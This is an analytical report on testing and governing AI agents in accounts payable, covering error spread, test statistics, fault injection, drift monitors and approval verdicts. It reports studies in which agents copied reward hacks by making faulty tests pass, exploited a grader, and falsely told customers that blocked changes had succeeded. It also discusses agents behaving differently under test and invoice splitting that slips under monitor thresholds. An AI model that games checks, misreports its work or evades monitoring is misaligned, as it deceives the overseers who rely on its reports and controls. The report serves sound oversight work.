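| Day 1, 11:00 | Treasury system and supplier portal | Applications | Both copy the wrong number in an hourly update |
| Day 1, 16:00 | Payment run | Process | €30,000 goes to the wrong account, and the ledger shows 12 invoices as paid |
| Day 2, 02:00 | Data warehouse | Data | It copies the supplier record and the ledger entries |
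| Day 2, 08:00 | Treasury department | Organisational unit | Its cash forecast leaves out €30,000 that the company still owes |
| Day 2, 16:00 | Payment run | Process | Three more invoices bring the total to €37,500 |
| Day 3, 16:00 | Payment run | Process | Three more bring it to €45,000 |
| Day 3, 17:00 | Purchasing department | Organisational unit | The supplier calls to ask why nobody has paid |

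The company loses €45,000 if it recovers none of the money. Two-thirds of the loss occurs in the first run, six hours after the edit, so better detection after that run could save at most €15,000. A check before 16:00 on day one could save the full €45,000.

The same €45,000 now appears in the ledger and the data warehouse and distorts the cash forecast. Examiners should count it once, where the money leaves the company, and add only the cost of correcting the other systems. The company also has to send €45,000 to the supplier's real account, but it owed that money anyway.

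The three copies create different problems. The treasury system keeps a list of accounts for manual payments, so an employee could later send money to the wrong account without opening the supplier record. Reports from the data warehouse show the supplier as fully paid, which may mislead anyone investigating its complaint. The portal shows the supplier the wrong account number, but this also gives the supplier a chance to catch the error. If it checks at 11:00 on day one, it has five hours to warn the company.

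If day three is the last working day of the month, the month-end accounts will understate the company's debts to suppliers by €45,000 until someone corrects them. The supplier may also refuse to deliver until it is paid. If deliveries stop for three days and the company has only two days' stock, production could stop for a day, which might cost more than the lost payments.

Staff in several departments have to deal with the consequences. Treasury asks the bank to recall 18 payments, accounts payable checks the agent's other recent edits, and purchasing negotiates with the supplier. If this takes 60 hours at €50 an hour, the work adds €3,000 in staff costs.

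### Calling the supplier before the first run

Suppose the company adds a checkpoint. Before the first payment to a changed account, someone in finance calls the supplier on a phone number the company had before the change request arrived. At 14:00 on day one, the supplier says that the account ending 7702 isn't theirs, and ten minutes later the finance team restores the old account number.

The call prevents all 18 wrong payments, the false ledger entries and the dispute over deliveries. The data warehouse isn't affected either, because it doesn't copy the supplier record until 02:00, when the record is already correct.

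The treasury system and the portal copied the wrong account number at 11:00. The portal's next update replaces it, but in this example the treasury system adds new accounts to its list without deleting old ones, so the wrong account stays available for manual payments until someone removes it. The fraudulent email is also still in the mailbox, so the agent may read it again the next morning and request the same change.

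If the supplier system saved a new account number only after the call, no other system could copy a wrong one. Legitimate changes would take effect later, though. With two bank-account changes a day and ten minutes per call, the calls themselves would take only 20 minutes a day. If nobody answers before 16:00, the payment system should hold that supplier's payments until the next run.

The call can fail if a fraudster changed the phone number in the supplier record a week earlier, or if a busy employee calls the number in the fraudulent email. If the calls caught 90% of the wrong changes, the expected loss from each wrong change would fall from €45,000 to €4,500. The call also wouldn't stop an agent from overpaying the right supplier.

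### How errors pass between agents

Agents can create links that an ordinary map of applications doesn't show. *The Agentic Governance Gap* (2026), an INFORMS opinion column that gives no data, mentions cases in which one agent's error influenced another agent's decision before anyone noticed. It adds that organisations often can't produce a complete list of their agents. Without that list, a company can't map the links between them.

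Some agents are linked because one takes another's output as fact. *Recursive Governance* (2026) draws a link whenever an agent uses another's output or calls it as a tool. If an agent fails its tests, every agent downstream may be working with corrupted data, so the method raises their risk scores, by 15 for a failed upstream agent and 5 for a blocked one. The researchers chose these numbers, so they aren't measured risks.

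The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical case in which a small coordination flaw makes agents repeatedly revise their plans and hand vague tasks to each other. The extra work strains the system until parts of it fail. Some agents then make up results, and the agents downstream accept them as true.

Errors can also spread through shared memory, like the notes file that passed a fraudster's account number to the accounts-payable agent. Correcting the supplier record doesn't correct the notes, so the graph needs a separate node for each shared file or memory, with links to all the agents that use it.

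Agents can also copy each other's methods. Google DeepMind had 100 agents work on 71 open mathematical problems. Import AI (2026) reports that one agent found a way to exploit the grading system, and the exploit spread through a shared library of successful work and later through messages between agents. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the platform automatically added every accepted proof to the library, so agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones. Some agents objected to the cheating, but nobody was actively monitoring the channel for complaints.

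### Vaid's experiments on copied cheating

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this kind of copying in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one visible test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would always fail it. The instructions forbade agents to get around the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance by writing code that returned that wrong answer.

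In many of the experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code. Vaid then changed what the record contained.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

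These figures come from several experiments, so small differences between the rows mean little. But accepting a cheat had a very large effect, and catching one didn't stop other agents from copying it. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them afterwards also cheated.

Some agents cheated without seeing a bad example. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Four of 68 team members cheated when they got an empty record and instructions without that sentence. Telling agents how the system approves work can apparently encourage them to aim for approval instead of a correct result.

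Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and nothing marked its work as accepted. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds when honest agents stayed silent. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On another problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so a planted cheater doesn't always lead others to cheat.

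Warnings helped most when they came early. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record showed as accepted. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

The cheating sometimes carried over to new work. When agents started a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting a new conversation for each task may therefore limit the spread, provided the agent can't read the old record.

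These results can't be applied directly to accounts payable. All the tasks involved programming, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and no honest solution could pass every test. An agent that can finish its work honestly has less reason to copy a cheat. Models also differ a lot. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

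Still, an agent handling payments could take a similar shortcut. It might enter an €8,000 invoice as two invoices of €4,000 so that neither payment needs approval. If the payment system accepts both and the company shares completed work with its other agents, those agents may start splitting invoices too. The company might lose no money on the first split, because it owed the supplier €8,000, but the approval rule would gradually stop working.

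Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. To apply this, the company could have a separate program check for split invoices before any work enters the shared library. The company should also stop agents from reading about blocked attempts in the evidence record, because the agents might copy those attempts. Vaid didn't test whether removing rejected cheats stops cheating from spreading.

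### Why the calculated blast radius is usually too small

If examiners include only links they have confirmed, the calculated blast radius is a lower bound, because the error may also spread along links they don't know about. If they include every conceivable link, they may overstate the spread, as the search in both directions did. It is useful to calculate both and investigate the links that account for most of the difference.

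Many of the unknown links lead outside the company. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that EU financial firms recorded 3,383 major IT incidents in 2025. According to Pillsbury (2026), dependencies on third parties caused nearly a third of them. The invented company may know which bank and portal provider it uses without knowing that both rely on the same cloud service.

Feedback loops can make an error return after someone has corrected it. Suppose the accounts-payable agent compares each supplier's bank details with its latest payments. On day three, staff restore the account ending 3391. The next morning, the agent finds that the last 18 payments went to the account ending 7702 and again requests a change to that account. A simple graph search visits each node once, so it would find the supplier record and the payment run but miss the second round of losses. *Recursive Governance* also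 assumes that the graph has no loops in its basic model. Examiners should look for loops separately and simulate several days of work to see whether the error comes back.

Errors and failed checks also tend to occur together. Suppose the finance team's confirmation and the call to the supplier each miss 10% of wrong account numbers. If the two checks are independent, both will miss only 1%, and the expected loss from each wrong change is €450. If both rely on the same falsified contact details, they could miss the same 10%, and the expected loss would be €4,500. An agent that misreads a new invoice layout may also repeat the mistake for every supplier that uses it, so an estimate based on one wrong record underestimates the losses on a day when that happens.

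Examiners can roughly estimate how many links they have missed with a method ecologists use to count animals. Two teams search separately, one through process logs and the other through interviews. Suppose the first team finds 40 links, the second finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. Together they have found 46 different links, and the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50, so about four are missing. The estimate assumes that the two methods find links independently. If both tend to miss the same links, such as those through an old spreadsheet that nobody mentions and that isn't recorded in any system, the true total is higher.

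## How much testing justifies a pass, and how long does it last?

The loss estimates for the accounts-payable agent depend on how often the agent makes a mistake and how often each check misses one. A company can measure both rates before the agent changes anything live, but measuring how often a check misses a mistake usually takes far fewer trials.

### Testing the agent and testing its controls

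A behaviour test gives the agent ordinary work and counts how often it makes mistakes. The agent may handle the same invoice differently on two runs, so the test only estimates its error rate.

A control test sends the control a request it should block, such as a €6,000 payment without approval. An agent that refuses a forbidden payment today may still make it tomorrow, but the payment system will give the same result each time, whichever model makes the request, because it only compares the amount with a threshold.

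Control tests cover only the routes that examiners try, and a control that depends on timing can fail occasionally. If the control is a model or a person, examiners have to estimate its error rate too, but they can plant errors instead of waiting for the agent to make them. The agent might take months to enter a wrong bank account number by itself, but examiners can plant 30 wrong numbers in a week and count how many the finance team catches.

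### What a clean record proves

If an agent fails at rate p and the trials are independent, it has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing n trials without a failure. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) uses this calculation to argue against letting an agent work unattended after ten clean runs, because ten runs can't distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time.

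The invented company's agent makes about 2,000 supplier-record edits a year:

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong edits a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | About 520 |
| 300 | 1% | About 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 2 |

The bound is the highest error rate that the test can't rule out, so the true rate may be much lower. The bound assumes that the company runs the test once. An agent that gets 1% of edits wrong has about a 5% chance of completing 300 without an error. If the company retests the same agent up to five times, the chance of at least one clean set rises to about 22%. *READY or Not* (2026) guards against a related problem by choosing its pass thresholds on one set of cases and freezing them before testing on 375 others.

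A single failure makes the test longer. To support the same 1% bound, the company needs about 470 trials if one fails and 630 if two fail. *CORE-RL* (2026) notes that the number of trials needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the permitted one.

Testing a control can save most of this work. Suppose the agent completes 300 supplier edits correctly, and the finance team catches all 30 planted wrong numbers by phone. With 95% confidence in each bound, the agent gets at most 1% of edits wrong, and the team misses at most about 10% of those. So at most about 0.1% of edits are wrong and go uncaught. Showing this by testing the agent alone would take 3,000 correct edits. The combined bound has at least 90% confidence, and it holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the agent's real ones.

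If a person reviews the agent's actions during the trials, a clean record may show only that the reviewer was careful. The company should therefore count every action the reviewer rejects or corrects as a failure by the agent.

### How consistently agents complete enterprise tasks

Recent benchmarks suggest that few agents would get through 300 varied tasks without a failure. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 systems on 555 simulated business tasks, such as customer support, payments and travel. An agent succeeds at a task only if it passes every check set for that task, which may cover its actions, their sequence, its reply and the final records. In one run, an agent checked out a $15.50 order twice. Its reply and the sequence of its actions looked correct, and only the check on the final records caught the doubled loyalty points.

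Success rates ranged from 64.3% to 83.6%. The best system, Gemini 3.8 Flash, averaged 85.5% over three rounds, but only 78.2% of tasks succeeded in all three.

The benchmark also measures whether agents follow policy. On 165 tasks with explicit prohibitions, the systems avoided every prohibited action and change in 91.2% of trials, but passed all the checks in only 66.8%. A company needs both figures because an agent can comply with a prohibition by doing too little. The 8.8% of trials with violations include attempts that a tool refused, so a good control could have stopped some of them.

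In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave each model 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks and checked the final records for wrong, missing and extra changes.

| Model | Successful attempts | Tasks completed in all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Qwen3.8-27B nevertheless completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once.

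A third benchmark, *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026), tested 19 models for misconduct on 41 tasks in simulated companies. A gateway let the agents read everything but blocked and recorded every attempted change. In 40% of the runs that produced an answer, the agent misbehaved, for example by telling a customer that a blocked change had gone through. The four models that misbehaved least, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Nova Pro, did so in 22% to 24% of runs. Nova Pro, however, did the task correctly in only 30 of 123 runs, compared with 88 for GPT-6 Astra. Each task contained a trap, so the rates of misconduct are probably much higher than in everyday work.

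Many of these tasks are harder than entering an invoice, and newer models may do better. But even the best score on the payment tasks in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, 95.9%, is far too low to meet a 1% bound on failures. An agent with that success rate would have about a one in 300,000 chance of completing 300 independent tasks without a failure. A company that wants a 1% bound will usually have to give the agent a much narrower task or rely on controls to catch its errors.

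### When 300 trials count as ten

The 3/n rule assumes independent trials, and repeated attempts at the same task are far from independent. If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would complete only about 0.03% of tasks in all 20 attempts. It completed 47.5%, because it nearly always succeeds on some tasks and often fails on others. Repeating a task therefore gives little evidence about performance on other tasks.

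Suppose the company tests 300 invoices from ten suppliers, and the agent reads each supplier's layout either correctly every time or wrongly every time. The 300 invoices then count as only ten trials, and the bound is 26% instead of 1%. Examiners should vary the suppliers, layouts, currencies and types of request, and report how many different kinds they tested.

Published safety results can have the same weakness. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines results from AI developers and warns that repeated attempts at one task can't replace independent trials. It adds that a reported 0% failure rate doesn't show there were no failures if the developer omits the number of trials or how it rounded the figure.

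A passed test is even weaker evidence when an adversary chooses the cases the agent will face. Suppose one in 10,000 possible emails would persuade the agent to request a fraudulent change. A test with 3,000 random emails would have a 74% chance of missing all of them, but a fraudster who finds one can send it every day. The company therefore needs people who search for such emails, and a control that stops the change however the fraudster words the request.

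Agents may also behave differently during a test. An agent might notice that the suppliers have made-up names or that payments never settle, and take more care than it would in live work. It might also aim for whatever the test rewards, as many of Vaid's agents did when their instructions explained how the system accepted work. In most of Sadon and colleagues' tasks, the gateway returned a message saying that the environment was read-only. In a few, it falsely reported that the change had succeeded, to test whether the agent behaved the same way without that clue.

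A company can look for such differences by comparing test runs with live work. If the agent refers 10% of unusual invoices to staff in the test but only 4% in live work, the test results probably no longer describe its behaviour. By contrast, a payment limit works the same way whether or not the model detects that it is being tested.

### From a replica to live work

The company can collect its evidence in four stages, giving the agent more freedom at each one.

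| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Replica: the agent changes records in a copy of the systems | Errors in rare and dangerous situations, which examiners can create in large numbers | Problems with anything the copy lacks, such as the bank |
| Shadow running: the agent gets real inputs, but a gateway blocks and records its writes | Mistakes on current work, by comparison with what employees enter | Harm to real systems, and how the agent deals with the results of its own changes |
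| Small live share: the agent does a limited part of the real work | Effects on real systems and people, and whether staff notice mistakes | Rare errors, and problems that appear only at full volume |
| Wider release | Rare errors and slow changes | Errors before they can do harm, because the work is already live |

Shadow running works best for tasks that end with a single write. If the gateway refuses a change, the agent may try something it wouldn't otherwise have done. If the gateway reports success without making the change, the agent may look for the result, such as a new payment, and not find it. When the agent's entry differs from an employee's, someone has to check which was right, since the agent may not have made the mistake.

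The riskiest actions are often too rare for live testing. At eight supplier edits a day, shadow running would take 38 working days to cover 300 edits and a year and a half to cover 3,000. If the agent then handled 5% of live edits, it would make one every two or three days and take three years to reach 300. Most of the evidence about supplier edits therefore has to come from the replica. Payments are easier to test live because 5% of them is 20 a day, so the agent would reach 300 in three weeks.

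Starting the live share with small payments to long-standing suppliers is sensible, but these are also the easiest payments. A clean record on them is weak evidence of how the agent will handle new suppliers or foreign currencies, so the company should assess each extension separately.

IMDA suggests limiting early releases by users, tools and systems, and gives the example of GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. GovTech first gave coding assistants only to its own employees, for use on lower-risk systems and without connections to external tool servers. During that phase, it began building central logging and testing the safeguards that the next group of users would need.

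### Breaking the controls on purpose

An agent can pass every ordinary test of a scenario and still fail the first time a control breaks. Fault injection tests for this by causing such faults deliberately. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces the practice in live systems to Netflix, whose engineers wrote programs that caused faults to check whether the service could handle them. A company testing an agent should inject faults in the replica first.

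| Fault | When to cause it | The scenario passes if |
|---|---|---|
| The policy engine goes down | While the agent works through a batch of invoices | No write goes ahead without a decision, and the agent doesn't report held work as finished |
| The log store fills up | After it saves the start of a record but before it saves the end | New writes stop, someone gets an alert, and staff can find out whether the last write took effect |
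| Someone revokes the agent's credential | After the agent reserves money in the budget but before it schedules the payment | The agent can't use another credential, and the software can still release the money |
| A check wrongly records "pass" | When the agent requests a payment to a blocked supplier | Another control stops the payment |

Revoking the agent's credential can expose a design mistake that is easy to miss. If the software also uses that credential for compensating actions, revoking it stops the clean-up as well as the agent. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) lists the false "pass" as a fault and rates it as hard to diagnose.

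*A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (2026) counts a fault as contained only if the system detects it, takes suitable action and still gives the user an output that meets the requirements, so stopping the agent isn't always enough. In accounts payable, an acceptable output might be a message that says 12 payments are waiting and explains why.

Examiners should also feed the agent believable but wrong data. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five combinations of model and agent software. Depending on the fault, they responded correctly in an average of 86% to 100% of trials when a tool failed to run, but only 42% to 52% when given bad data. The models, which included GPT-4.1 mini, are now old, but the reason for the gap still applies. An error message warns the agent that something is wrong, whereas an outdated bank account number looks like any other. Using a larger model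 may not solve the problem, according to *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026).

### Where errors enter long tasks

Tests that check only the final result can miss where a failure began. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a November study, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems to their earliest likely causes. In the larger of their two data sets, the median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before an error became visible was 67% of the run's length.

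In 68 of the 95 runs, something the agents had seen or written contradicted the error before the failure, but an agent acted on it in only seven. In one run, a checking agent noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response completely removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next step but kept the false belief behind it.

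The study also judged which controls could have reached each error:

| Control | Share of runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agent ignored | 74% |
| A definition of the task and its limits, fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking the agent's beliefs against the actual systems before it acts | 43% |
| Rules that stop an agent that is making no progress | 40% |
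| Requiring a source for every stored fact | 38% |

Restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In most of the others, the agent would have repeated its faulty plan.

These percentages are judgements, because nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place. Claude, an AI model, annotated the sample. The tasks were research questions and programming in isolated environments, and none involved changes to shared business systems. The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often an independent judge would object to good work.

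Wang and colleagues also found a fault outside the agents' reasoning. In 26 of 58 runs in one group, a provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those 26, the software running the agents then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A company should therefore test the whole scenario, including that software.

To test an accounts payable agent, examiners could put a wrong account number in the first document it reads and leave the correct one in the supplier system. They should record which check detects the conflict, and whether the wrong number is still in the agent's notes after someone corrects the record.

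### When a pass lapses

A pass applies only to the scenario the company tested. IMDA recommends defining in advance which changes trigger a review, including model updates, tool changes, new business conditions and declining performance.

| Change | What it puts in doubt | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or instructions | All results about the agent's behaviour | Stored test cases, then shadow running |
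| New tool or permission | What the agent can reach or combine | The list of possible effects, and control tests on every new route |
| New data source | How the agent handles false or malicious text | Attacks through that source |
| New dependent system | The blast radius and the rollback plan | The dependency graph and a rollback drill |
| Measured drift | Whether the test cases still resemble the work | Tests with recent cases |

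Tests of a payment limit remain valid after a model update if the limit and the routes to it stay the same. Tests of the model's behaviour have to be repeated, and each new version may be replaced before it has been tested enough. If the provider replaces the model every three months, shadow running can cover only about 500 supplier edits per version. Even with no errors, that supports an upper bound of only 0.6% on the error rate.

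IMDA allows a lighter review for minor changes such as refining a prompt, though it warns that small changes can have large effects. One new sentence in the prompt telling the agent to trust emails from known suppliers could do more damage than a new model. Basing the level of review on what a change could affect is safer than basing it on how small the change looks. A pass should also have an expiry date, in case a supplier changes something without telling the company.

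### Can a company put a bound on risk it can't observe?

Some changes in behaviour have no obvious trigger, so the company also needs to monitor the agent. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose a rule for deciding whether an agent may take an action x:

allow x if S(x) ≥ B(x) + ε, where B(x) = U(x) + SB(x) + RG(x)

S is the estimated probability that the action fits the agent's normal behaviour, and ε is a safety margin. B is meant to be an upper bound on unobserved risk. It combines drift in behaviour (U), unequal treatment of groups (SB), and the difference between how an action looks alone and what it means in a sequence (RG).

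To measure drift, their software compares the agent's recent actions with a reference period:

D = Σ p(k) × log₂(p(k) / q(k))

Here p(k) is the recent share of actions of type k, and q(k) is their share in the reference period. D is zero if the two sets of shares are identical. The software calculates D separately for the last 300 transaction outcomes and the last 200 tool calls. It sets each alarm threshold by simulating 5,000 samples of normal behaviour, so that the chance of either alarm going off falsely is at most 1% at each check.

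Suppose supplier edits normally make up 2% of the agent's tool calls and payments the other 98%. If edits double to 4%, D is about 0.011 bits. With a window of 200 calls, this method would raise an alarm only at 11 or more edits, compared with the usual four. It could detect an agent that suddenly starts rewriting supplier records, but not one that makes the usual number of edits and enters a wrong account number in every one, because the mix of tool calls doesn't change and D stays at zero.

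One of Marín and Chaudhary's examples shows a similar gap. An attacker tries to make five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination to avoid a $5,000 approval threshold. After four transfers, the drift measure is 0.002 bits, far below its threshold of 0.085, and the overall health score has barely changed. A separate rule blocks the fifth transfer because someone had anticipated this kind of fraud and written the rule to catch it.

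In another example, an agent that screens loan applications gradually starts treating a minority group worse. The software predicts that the agent's overall score will reach zero in 1,219 operations, but the fairness measure would cross its limit in about 181. Marín and Chaudhary call such estimates conservative, but this one overestimates the time left, which is the more dangerous error. They also track each measure separately, which leads the software to act in time in this example.

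The formula for B therefore doesn't give a true upper bound. The software decides by running separate checks, any of which can block the action, rather than by adding up the three terms. Marín and Chaudhary call the rule a design principle and conjecture that the three terms are complete. They report no measured detection rates and acknowledge that an attacker who understands the thresholds could stay below them.

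Detected drift is still a good reason to retest, and automatic adjustments that can only tighten the controls are a sensible precaution, because an attacker can't trick the software into loosening them. To limit the damage from unforeseen failures, the company has to cap the agent's effects directly. The €20,000 daily limit on payments to recently changed accounts applies whatever caused the change, as long as every payment is checked against it.

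## How are the findings turned into a pass or a fail?

The examiners' findings about the accounts-payable agent come in different forms: a list of payments the payment system blocked, a rollback time in minutes and a possible loss in euros. Someone has to combine them into one decision, and the method they choose can determine whether the agent passes.

### Averages and minimum conditions

Suppose examiners score a scenario out of ten on four conditions. It gets 9 for controls, 9 for evidence, 2 for rollback and 8 for containment (how well the company can limit the harm from a wrong change). The average is 7, so the scenario clears a threshold of 6.5 even though the company can't reliably undo the agent's mistakes. Even with a zero for rollback, the average would be 6.5.

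The alternative is to set a minimum score for each condition, such as 6, and refuse any scenario that scores below the minimum on any condition. This scenario would then fail because its rollback score is too low.

Minimum scores make sense when a high score on one condition can't make up for a low score on another. A detailed log shows where a payment went but doesn't bring the money back. An average also hides the difference between this scenario and one that scores 7 on every condition and has no serious gap. A team could raise its average by improving its logs from 9 to 10 without improving rollback.

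Giving rollback more weight doesn't solve the problem. If the other three conditions shared the remaining weight equally, rollback would need 32.5% of the total for this scenario to drop to the threshold. With those weights, a scenario that scored 2 for controls and 9 for everything else would still pass, with about 7.4.

The case for scores is that minimums can be too harsh, especially if there are many of them and examiners sometimes make mistakes. Suppose a scenario meets all 20 compulsory conditions, but examiners have a 5% chance of wrongly failing it on each one. If those mistakes are independent, the company will refuse the scenario 64% of the time. The list of compulsory conditions should therefore be short, and teams should be able to challenge a finding with new evidence.

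Scores can also help the people who decide. In the regulated IT organisation described in *Learning from Change* (2026), engineers assess how likely a change is to fail and how much damage it could do. The researchers added a score that predicts incidents, but the product owner still has to approve the release and accept its risks. The invented company could likewise use scores to decide which weaknesses to fix first, while the minimum conditions determine the verdict.

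### When containment can replace rollback

A strict minimum for rollback would rule out some fairly harmless uses. For example, an agent might send €10 vouchers to customers whose deliveries arrived late. The company can't take a voucher back once a customer has spent it, but if software limits the total to €500, few companies would refuse the scenario for that reason. The rule can allow for this:

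pass = controls AND evidence AND containment AND (rollback OR an accepted maximum loss)

Before the agent starts work, someone has to state the largest possible permanent loss in euros and accept it. This is different from letting a high containment score make up for a low rollback score.

The substitution is reasonable only if software enforces the limit on every route. The limit also has to cover everything the agent could do before anyone noticed a problem, so a daily limit isn't enough without a cap on the running total.

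The loss must also be the company's own. A company can decide to risk €500 of its money, but it can't accept the disclosure of medical records on a patient's behalf.

Controls and evidence have no such substitute, because the loss has no limit unless a control is enforced, and nobody can tell whether that limit held without evidence.

### Admit, narrow or refuse

The company can reach one of three verdicts. If a scenario meets every compulsory condition, the company admits it as proposed. The agent may then do everything in the scenario until the verdict expires or a change reopens it.

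A scenario is admitted with a narrower scope if the company can remove the actions that failed and still have a useful agent. IMDA's framework gives the example of Bank of Singapore, whose agents read customers' financial documents and draft a memo on the source of their wealth. The agents can't decide whether to accept a customer, and human reviewers check and approve the memo.

The company refuses a scenario if removing the failed actions would leave nothing worth doing, or if there isn't enough evidence to judge it. An untested rollback counts as a failure. Refusal needn't be permanent, and Dayos plans to reconsider some of the IT tasks it withholds from its agent as safeguards improve. To make a refusal useful, the company names the condition that failed and the test result that would change the verdict. OpenAI similarly advises that when a control blocks a task, operators should know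 which limit stopped it and what evidence would justify an exception.

Narrowing the agent's scope has to include narrowing its permissions. If the company tells the agent only to draft supplier edits, but its account can still save them, only the instruction stops the agent from saving them.

A refusal can fail in the same way. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a review can record a rejection while the action remains possible. It recommends tracing a proposed action through to its lasting effect, to check whether rejection blocks every path and whether a modified action needs new approval. The author's approval queue, meant to reserve certain decisions for people, failed this audit. The invented company can run the same check by refusing a test scenario and then trying to start it.

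### Who decides, and who can make an exception

Someone who is accountable for the business process and its losses should decide whether the agent passes. In the invented company, that is the head of accounts payable. The team that built the agent has an interest in seeing it pass, and the examiners should report what they found without having to defend a deadline.

Published examples divide the work similarly. PwC Singapore uses agents to draft sections of internal reports. According to IMDA, the owner of the use case remains accountable for it, a technology risk team advises on controls, another team builds and monitors the application, and the people who use the drafts review them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to write legal accountability and risk ownership into their policies.

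The owner can always narrow or refuse a scenario but shouldn't be able to admit one that fails a compulsory condition. Admitting one requires an exception from someone more senior, here the finance director. IMDA sensibly adds that people shouldn't give an agent permissions they don't have themselves. A purchasing manager who can't approve payments therefore can't authorise an agent to approve them.

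OpenAI prefers temporary grants to permanent increases in an agent's authority, but doesn't suggest how long they should last. One option is for each grant to last only as long as the task it covers. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a credential for that payroll cycle only. The credential specifies which employee records the agent may use and the maximum total it may transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits.

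The invented company could limit exceptions to five working days and have the agent's extra permission expire automatically. If a team asks for the same exception again, the company should treat it as a new scenario and examine it.

Whoever signs an exception should see what it could cost. Suppose two people who approve payments are ill, and the head of accounts payable asks to raise the approval threshold from €5,000 to €10,000 for five days. If 12 invoices a day fall between those amounts and average €7,000, the company would pay out €420,000 without approval. Most of that money would probably go to the right recipients, but the finance director may prefer to train another approver.

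### What published guidance would allow

The six cyber agencies' May 2026 guidance is the strictest. Its introduction tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. But it later recommends human approval for high-impact actions such as deleting critical records, which few agents would attempt if they did only low-risk work. It also describes giving agents more access and autonomy in phases, and its conclusion advises "beginning with" low-risk tasks. It can therefore be read either as a ban on riskier uses or as advice to start small.

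Readers may miss the restriction. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026), one of the six, announced the guidance with a summary that advises against broad or unrestricted access but omits the sentence limiting agents to low-risk tasks.

Version 1.5 of Singapore's framework has no such restriction. IMDA asks companies to weigh the possible harm against its likelihood. Harm depends on factors such as how much error the use case can tolerate, whether the agent handles sensitive data and whether its actions are reversible, while likelihood depends on factors such as the agent's autonomy and the task's complexity. The company then decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable. IMDA includes Terminal 3's payroll agent as a case study, although payroll is hard to describe as low-risk or non-sensitive.

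IMDA's advice differs between financial agents. Its case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant with few security controls at launch, advises against using the software in its default form in systems that handle financial transactions.

OpenAI's checklist is mainly about giving an agent more access. A company should first document how the agent could fail or be misused, what can influence its decisions and which sensitive actions need approval. The checklist also calls for an independent check before an agent sends money, changes records or contacts customers. OpenAI sells agents and benefits when companies expand their use, but its checklist places conditions on that expansion.

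| Guidance | Main condition | What the company must decide | Likely result for an agent that pays suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | The task is low-risk and non-sensitive | What counts as low-risk, and when to expand | Refuse, or start with drafting only |
| IMDA | The remaining risk is tolerable | How much risk to tolerate | Admit with limits and human approval at important points |
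| OpenAI | Documented risks, limited authority and independent checks | Which checks are good enough | Admit if an independent check comes before each payment |

None of the three documents sets a numerical pass mark or specifies how much rollback is enough. Two careful companies could follow the same document and reach different verdicts, so a company that claims to comply should also publish its own minimum conditions, at least internally.

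The six agencies and IMDA also raise the prior question of whether the task needs an agent. Conventional software can schedule a payment when an invoice exactly matches a purchase order. The invented company may need an agent only for invoices that don't match, which would reduce the number of payments at risk.

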